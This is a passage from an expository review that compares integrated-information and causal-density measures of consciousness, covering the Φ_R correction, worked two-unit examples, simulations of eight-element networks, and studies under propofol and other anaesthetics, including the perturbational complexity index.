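Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond integrated information*, found a more direct remedy. They divided the information between a two-part system's past and present into 16 components, according to whether it is redundant, unique to one part or synergistic at each of the two times. Φ_E contains all the components that involve synergy, plus the information that moves from one part to the other. It then subtracts the component that is redundant in both past and present. Adding this component back gives the measure now called Φ_R:

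Φ_R = Φ_E + (information redundant in both past and present).

They tested the correction on a pair of noisy logic gates. As they made the noise in the two gates more correlated, Φ_E fell below zero while the corrected version approached zero.

The correction depends on the measure of redundancy, and researchers have not agreed on one. One simple measure is the smallest of the four mutual informations between either part's past and either part's present. Different measures can give different values of Φ_R for the same data.

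Φ_R also still combines several kinds of integration. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues described three pairs of on-off elements that all have a Φ_E of 0.69 nats and no redundancy:

- One element copies the other's previous state.
- One element switches on only if the two previously differed.
- Both elements behave randomly, except that the number switched on stays odd or stays even.

Information moves between the elements of the first pair, but in the third pair it persists only in the pair as a whole. Φ_E and Φ_R each give all three pairs the same score.

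### Whether IIT's own Φ exists for a brain

Later versions of IIT kept the assumption of equally likely states and made the calculation much more demanding. One reason is that Φ depends on how finely one describes a system. Balduzzi and Tononi described an element that fires only if eight others were all active. When it fires, the nine elements have a Φ of 5.55 nats. But if the ninth element is really a small tree of two-input gates, the tree has a bottleneck and Φ is only 0.69 nats. In current IIT, the correct description, or "graining", is the one that maximises integrated information, so finding it requires searching every way of dividing a system into units, states and time steps.

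A single graining can also contain an enormous amount of structure. In an overview of IIT subtitled *A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, Tononi and Boly (2026) give upper limits of 2ⁿ − 1 "distinctions" for n on-off units and 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 "relations" among them. For eight units, the limits are 255 distinctions and about 6 × 10⁷⁶ relations.

Barrett and Mediano (2019) argued in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined for general physical systems* that Phi may have no definite value to compute, a problem that a faster computer would not solve. They pointed out that the theory, as it then stood, needed a measure of distance between states but had no principled way to choose one. They also argued that the old restrictions to discrete states and memoryless dynamics now posed a deeper problem, because IIT takes the maximum over all grainings, and a single graining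 without a definite value leaves that maximum undefined.

Their example is a quantity that moves up or down by one at random at each step, while an observer records only whether it is above some threshold. The chance that it will still be above the threshold after the next step depends on how far above it is now. A random walk has no stationary distribution to give the probabilities of these distances, so the observer's record doesn't determine that chance.

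Tegmark (2016) pointed out in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* that one can eliminate a finite memory by including past states in the definition of the present one. For the pendulum, this means treating the last two positions as a single state. But this produces a new graining, and IIT still requires a value for the old one. Barrett and Mediano add that repeatedly extending the history need not lead to a stable answer, as with the random walk.

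IIT's proponents have answered part of this critique. Hendren and colleagues say that the current version of the theory uses the only measure of information that meets the theory's requirements, which would remove the arbitrary choice of distance. They present the successive formulas as progress towards a measure that captures every essential property of experience. Barrett and colleagues, including Seth and Barnett, concentrated on memory and continuous variables when they restated the critique in April 2026.

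The best defence on those points rests on two assumptions that Tononi and Boly make, though they make them to guarantee that maxima and minima exist. They assume that the physical world consists of a finite number of smallest units, and that these units change state in discrete steps. If the units are also memoryless, one can in principle treat all their states as equally likely and derive the probabilities for every coarser description. The random walk would no longer be a counterexample, because it needs an unlimited range of values.

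Barrett and colleagues object that the most successful fundamental theories in physics describe continuous fields, and that IIT offers no physical justification for its discrete units. Tononi and Boly's assumptions could still be true, and Φ might then have a definite value for a brain. But the assumptions would not provide a way to find that value, because no one has a model of a brain at the level of its smallest units.

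### Proxies and approximations

Barrett and colleagues conclude that measures computed from brain data are proxies for Φ, not approximations to it. An approximation requires a well-defined target and some limit on the error. Newton's theory approximates Einstein's for the path of a rocket because physicists can calculate how much the two predictions will differ. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living because no formula connects the two, and on this view Φ_E is a proxy for Φ in the same way.

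Researchers disagree less about computing integrated information than the debate over definitions suggests. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues presented the current version of IIT in 2023 and claim that its postulates apply in principle to any system of units in a state. But Hendren and colleagues accept that the full method can currently be applied only to very simple systems of discrete, on-off units, and they describe measures of brain activity as rough proxies. They add that these measures address only two of the theory's requirements, information and integration, and treat information from an outside observer's point of view.

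This limits what experiments with Φ_E can show about IIT. If Φ_E fell under anaesthesia, the result would support weak IIT but not confirm the identity claim. If Φ_E rose, a defender of IIT could reply that Φ had fallen, and no known limit on the difference between Φ_E and Φ would rule that out.

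## The measures compared on model networks and brain recordings

### Systems of two units

The measures can disagree even in a network of two units, x and y. Each unit receives Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 at every step, the regressions use values from one step back, and causal density is the mean Granger causality over the two directions. Two units can be split in only one way, so Φ_E can be calculated without searching for the weakest split. Neural complexity is the mutual information between the units at the same moment.

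Suppose that each unit drives the other with a weight of 0.5, ignores its own past and has its own independent noise:

xₜ = 0.5 yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, and yₜ = 0.5 xₜ₋₁ + ηₜ.

The variance v of each unit satisfies v = 0.25v + 1, so v is 4/3. A unit's own last value doesn't help predict it, so the error variance is 4/3 until the other unit's last value is included, which reduces it to 1. Granger causality is therefore log(4/3), or 0.288 nats, in both directions. (With an unlimited history it would be 0.223, because each unit affects itself indirectly two steps later.) Φ_E is also 0.288 nats, since the pair carries that much information about its own past and the separate units carry none about theirs. Neural complexity is zero because the units influence each other only after a delay and are therefore uncorrelated at any single moment.

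If the coupling is removed and the two noises have a correlation of 0.9, neural complexity jumps to −½ log(1 − 0.9²), or 0.830 nats. Causal density and Φ_E are both zero, because nothing carries over from one step to the next. Neural complexity can thus be high in a system whose elements do not interact.

The most awkward case combines coupling with shared noise. All four weights, including each unit's dependence on its own past, are set to 0.4, and the noise correlation stays at 0.9. The units are then nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.96. Neural complexity is 1.31 nats, its highest value yet, while causal density is only 0.03. The pair carries 0.51 nats about its own past, and each unit alone carries 0.48, almost all of it the same information. Φ_E subtracts this shared information twice, so its value is −0.45. With redundancy set to the smallest of the four mutual informations,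 0.48 nats, Φ_R is 0.03.

With the same weights but independent noise, the values are quite different:

| System | Neural complexity | Causal density | Φ_E | Φ_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual driving, independent noise | 0 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| No coupling, noise correlation 0.9 | 0.830 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All weights 0.4, independent noise | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| All weights 0.4, noise correlation 0.9 | 1.31 | 0.03 | −0.45 | 0.03 |

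The coupling and the information that the pair carries about its past are the same in the last two rows. The only change is that the units are no longer differentiated from each other. A measure of dynamical complexity should therefore fall towards zero, as causal density and Φ_R do, but neural complexity rises tenfold and Φ_E falls below zero.

### Six measures on eight-element networks

Seth, Barrett and Barnett had compared causal density and integrated information in simulations in 2011. In 2018 Mediano and colleagues, who included Seth and Barrett, widened the comparison to six measures. They added four to causal density and Φ_E:

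- stochastic interaction, Barrett and Seth's alternative to Φ_E that cannot be negative;
- integrated synergy, the information about the future that the parts provide only in combination;
- decoder-based integrated information, which is the information about the past that a decoder loses by ignoring the links between the parts;
- geometric integrated information, the distance from the system to the most similar one whose parts have no connections but may still be correlated.

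To keep the choice of split from complicating the results, they considered only even splits, four elements against four, and took the lowest value without correcting for size. This avoids the unstable correction in the original Φ_E. It also means that causal density in this study measures transfer between two halves of a network rather than between single elements.

They began with the two-unit system whose weights are all 0.4 and gradually raised the noise correlation. Only causal density, integrated synergy and the decoder-based measure approached zero as the units became copies of each other. Stochastic interaction grew without limit, and the geometric measure did not change.

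The contrasts were milder in a larger network. In one of the irregular eight-element networks that Barrett and Seth had evolved for high Φ_E, causal density still rose with coupling and fell with noise correlation, but it fell much less steeply. Φ_E no longer became negative. Integrated synergy, which had fallen with noise correlation in the pair, now rose slightly. Evidently, a measure that behaves well in a two-element system may not behave the same way in a network of eight.

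Mediano and colleagues then compared six wiring patterns with independent noise, scaling each network to the same overall coupling strength. All six measures were lowest for the uniform network, and four of them, including Φ_E, were highest for the one-way ring. That reverses Barrett and Seth's result, in which the one-way ring had half the Φ_E of the two-way ring. The scaling is probably the reason, because it gives each connection a weight of 0.9 in the one-way ring but 0.45 in the two-way ring, where every element has two inputs. On this evidence, which ring is more integrated depends on what the comparison holds fixed, and there is no agreed scaling for brains.

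Causal density was highest for the bred network with variable connection strengths and second highest for the one-way ring. A "small-world" network ranked only fifth of six on causal density and fourth on Φ_E, though neuroscientists often treat small-world wiring as a sign of a complex network.

The broadest test used randomly wired networks. At a fixed overall coupling strength, every measure except the geometric one was highest at an intermediate density of connections. Mediano and colleagues also plotted each measure against the average correlation between elements to see whether it peaked at intermediate values. Causal density, integrated synergy, and the decoder-based and geometric measures did, while Φ_E mostly declined as correlation rose.

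No two of the six measures agreed throughout. Mediano and colleagues called the behaviour of Φ_E "erratic", and found it more so when they searched all splits instead of only even ones. They recommended further work on causal density, integrated synergy and the decoder-based measure. This result is good for causal density but limited, because every network was small, linear and Gaussian, and the test was whether a measure responds to differentiation and integration. Brain recordings are needed to test whether either property is related to conscious level.

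### Granger causality under propofol

The first results from anaesthesia were the opposite of those expected. In *Granger Causality Analysis of Steady-State Electroencephalographic Signals during Propofol-Induced Anaesthesia*, Barrett, Murphy and colleagues (2012) re-analysed EEG from seven people who were resting awake and then unconscious under propofol. They used the scalp voltages to estimate activity in the anterior and posterior cingulate cortices, which lie towards the front and back of the brain's midline. If anaesthesia reduces causal density, one might expect these regions to predict each other less well.

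To address problems that had troubled earlier work, Barrett and colleagues cut each recording into two-second segments, short enough to be roughly stationary, and used 80 milliseconds of history in the regressions. To remove the upward bias, they also paired segments from one region with segments recorded at different times in the other. Any Granger causality between mismatched segments is spurious, so they subtracted its average from the real estimates. They then confirmed on simulated data that this brought the estimates close to the known values.

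Over all frequencies together, Granger causality rose in at least one direction in six of the seven people, though some of these increases were significant only before correction for multiple tests. The clearest changes were at the higher frequencies, from 12 to 40 cycles per second. Synchrony between the regions also tended to rise, but less consistently, and it fell sharply in two people at those higher frequencies.

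Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that the increases "appear to challenge" theories based on causal density and integrated information, and offered two possible explanations. The first was that the rise reflected pathological integration at the expense of differentiation, as in a seizure. This can only be part of the explanation, because Granger causality falls towards zero as two signals become copies. The synchrony would have to abolish differentiation across the brain while leaving the two regions' signals different enough to help predict each other. The second was that an unrecorded source, perhaps deep in the brain, drove both regions at different delays. This is quite possible, since the regressions included no third signal to control for such a source.

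In 2020, Pullon and colleagues, who suggested the name "Granger precedence", found the opposite. They analysed EEG recorded from many scalp electrodes as 16 adults slowly lost and regained responsiveness under propofol. Granger causality fell abruptly across the whole scalp around the time people stopped responding, and recovered when they began to respond again.

Both groups used the same drug, so their results probably differ because of what they measured. Barrett and colleagues compared two steady states and looked at one pathway, which slow waves are known to travel along during sleep and anaesthesia. Pullon and colleagues covered far more of the brain and followed the transition itself. But the mixing of sources at the scalp can distort Pullon's results, and estimating the activity of specific regions reduces this problem. Pullon's subjects were also performing tasks while awake, whereas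 Barrett's were resting, so some of the fall could reflect the end of the tasks.

Neither result measures causal density for the brain. Two regions yield only two of the thousands of Granger causalities that a system-wide average would include, and these two could rise while the rest fell. The 2020 study gives better evidence of a general decline, but it too analysed electrodes in pairs, without conditioning on the others. If a common rhythm reaches many electrodes, its loss could lower all the pairwise values at once.

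### Integrated information in four species

The most direct comparison of the candidate measures on brain recordings appeared in January 2026. In *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) analysed functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of 15 people, 43 mice, four marmosets and two sets of macaques, awake and under various anaesthetics. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. The researchers calculated each measure from the signals of every pair of brain regions, then averaged over all the pairs.

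Three of their measures are familiar. The first is Φ_R, with the minimum redundancy used above. They label the second Φ_2008, after Balduzzi and Tononi's paper, but their formula uses the states the brain visits rather than a uniform past, so it is Φ_E for a pair of regions. The third, their causal density, is the sum of the two transfer entropies in each pair, which equals the mean Granger causality for Gaussian signals.

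Φ_R behaved much as a measure of conscious level should. It fell under every anaesthetic in every species except for one drug combination in mice, medetomidine with isoflurane, a light regimen. In the human volunteers, it rose again when they recovered. The other two measures did badly:

| Species | Φ_R | Causal density | Φ_E (their Φ_2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Fell, then recovered | Fell, did not recover | No change |
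| Macaques | Fell | No significant change | No change |
| Marmosets | Fell | No significant change | Rose |
| Mice | Fell with one of two regimens | Rose where it changed | Rose |

Φ_E was also negative in several of the datasets, so the double subtraction seen in the two-unit system is a problem in practice as well as in theory.

Besides removing consciousness, anaesthetics have other effects on the body, including changes to blood flow, which fMRI depends on. The second set of macaques helps with this difficulty because they were woken while propofol continued to flow, by an electrode stimulating the central thalamus, deep in the brain. Φ_R rose when they woke, and rose most at the higher current, which also aroused them most. Strong stimulation of a neighbouring part of the thalamus did not wake the animals and had no detectable effect on Φ_R. Weak stimulation there produced a small but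 significant rise in Φ_R without waking them. Luppi and colleagues reported this exception but could only speculate about its cause.

Luppi and colleagues used the same macaques to compare the measures in a single regression. They predicted a behavioural arousal score, from 0 (completely unresponsive) to 11 (fully alert), using Φ_R, Φ_E, causal density and the net flow of information, which is high when more information passes one way than the other. Together the four predictors explained 57% of the variance in arousal. Φ_R accounted for 51% of the explained variance, or about 29% of the total, which is a respectable share but far from enough to measure arousal by Φ_R alone. Net flow came second, with less than half the share of Φ_R. When they added ordinary correlation between regions as a fifth predictor, Φ_R still accounted for 46% of the explained variance, against 15% for correlation.

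The decomposition of information gives a reason why Φ_R might do better than causal density. Both measures count information that moves from one region to the other, but only Φ_R also counts information that ends up in the two regions jointly and can't be recovered from either alone. If anaesthesia mainly destroys this joint information, causal density will hardly change.

Another possible explanation is that fMRI puts causal density at a disadvantage. Blood oxygen changes over seconds, which is too slow to reveal most of the influence that causal density is meant to count. Luppi and colleagues also did not condition on all other regions, as Seth and his colleagues' definition requires. The study shows that pairwise, unconditioned causal density is a poor guide to anaesthesia in fMRI. The 2012 and 2020 results do not show whether a conditioned version computed from fast electrical recordings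 would do better or worse.

Φ_R was averaged over pairs of regions, so it missed information that only three or more regions carry together. To check whether this mattered, Luppi and colleagues drew 2,000 random sets of six regions, split each into two groups of three and calculated Φ_R between the groups. The effects became stronger, and both mouse regimens now produced a significant fall. This is reassuring, though an arbitrary split of six regions is still far from the weakest split of a whole brain. They also repeated the analysis after subtracting the values from surrogate signals with no real link between past and future, and the results barely changed.

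The choice of redundancy measure is harder to check. The measure Luppi and colleagues used compares only amounts of information. If two regions each carry 0.4 nats about the future, it counts the 0.4 nats as shared, even if the regions carry different information. They say that other redundancy measures have given consistent results.

A more serious limit is that the study measured responsiveness, not consciousness. Monkeys and mice cannot report afterwards whether they were dreaming. Φ_R fell in macaques under ketamine as it did under propofol, yet people who are unresponsive under ketamine often have vivid experiences. The macaques may have been anaesthetised too deeply to experience anything. But if they were having experiences, Φ_R was tracking the loss of contact with the world, and would fail as a measure of conscious level in exactly the cases where behaviour is misleading.

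Some of the people who made the comparison have a stake in Φ_R. Mediano and Rosas, who introduced the decomposition behind it, are among the paper's authors, and the paper calls Φ_R "our revised measure". Also, only two monkeys underwent the stimulation, so the many scans behind the regression are far from independent observations. These problems don't make the finding wrong, and favourable choices alone could not easily produce the agreement across species and drugs. A group with no stake in Φ_R should repeat the comparison, preferably with people who can say what they experienced.

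### The perturbational complexity index

Another measure has already gone through that kind of test. Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced the perturbational complexity index in 2013, and it comes from the same idea of combining differentiation with integration. Instead of listening to spontaneous activity, an experimenter knocks on the brain and records the echo:

1. A coil held against the head delivers a magnetic pulse that excites a patch of cortex.
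2. EEG records the response over the next few hundred milliseconds.
3. A computer works out which parts of the cortex responded at each moment, and writes the result as a grid of ones and zeros.
4. A compression algorithm measures how far the grid can shrink, with an adjustment for the proportion of ones.

In deep sleep, the response tends to stay near the coil or spread as one stereotyped wave. Both patterns compress well and give a low index. The index is high only when the response reaches many areas and differs among them.

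Because the experimenter decides when the pulse occurs, a hidden rhythm that drives two regions together cannot be mistaken for an effect of one on the other, as it can with Granger causality and Φ_R. But the index is also only a proxy for Φ, since it does not compare a whole with its parts, and stimulating one patch of cortex is far less than the intervention IIT requires.

In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues calibrated the index on 150 healthy and brain-injured people whose state of consciousness was not in doubt. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. Those counted as conscious included volunteers who lay unresponsive under ketamine and reported dreams when they woke, the case that the macaque study could not settle. The group then tested patients with disorders of consciousness. The index exceeded the cutoff in 36 of 38 patients in a minimally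 conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, and in 9 of 43 patients diagnosed as vegetative, meaning awake but with no sign of awareness. Those nine cannot report what they experience, but the calibration gives a reason to take their readings seriously. Causal density and Φ_R have not been calibrated in a comparable way.

The perturbational index needs a magnetic stimulator, a compatible EEG system and staff who can run both at a bedside, whereas passive measures need only a recording. Schartner, who developed measures of the diversity of spontaneous brain signals in a doctoral thesis at Sussex, accepted that these measures may be less sensitive and less specific than the index. But they are quick to compute and work on resting recordings that hospitals and laboratories already have.
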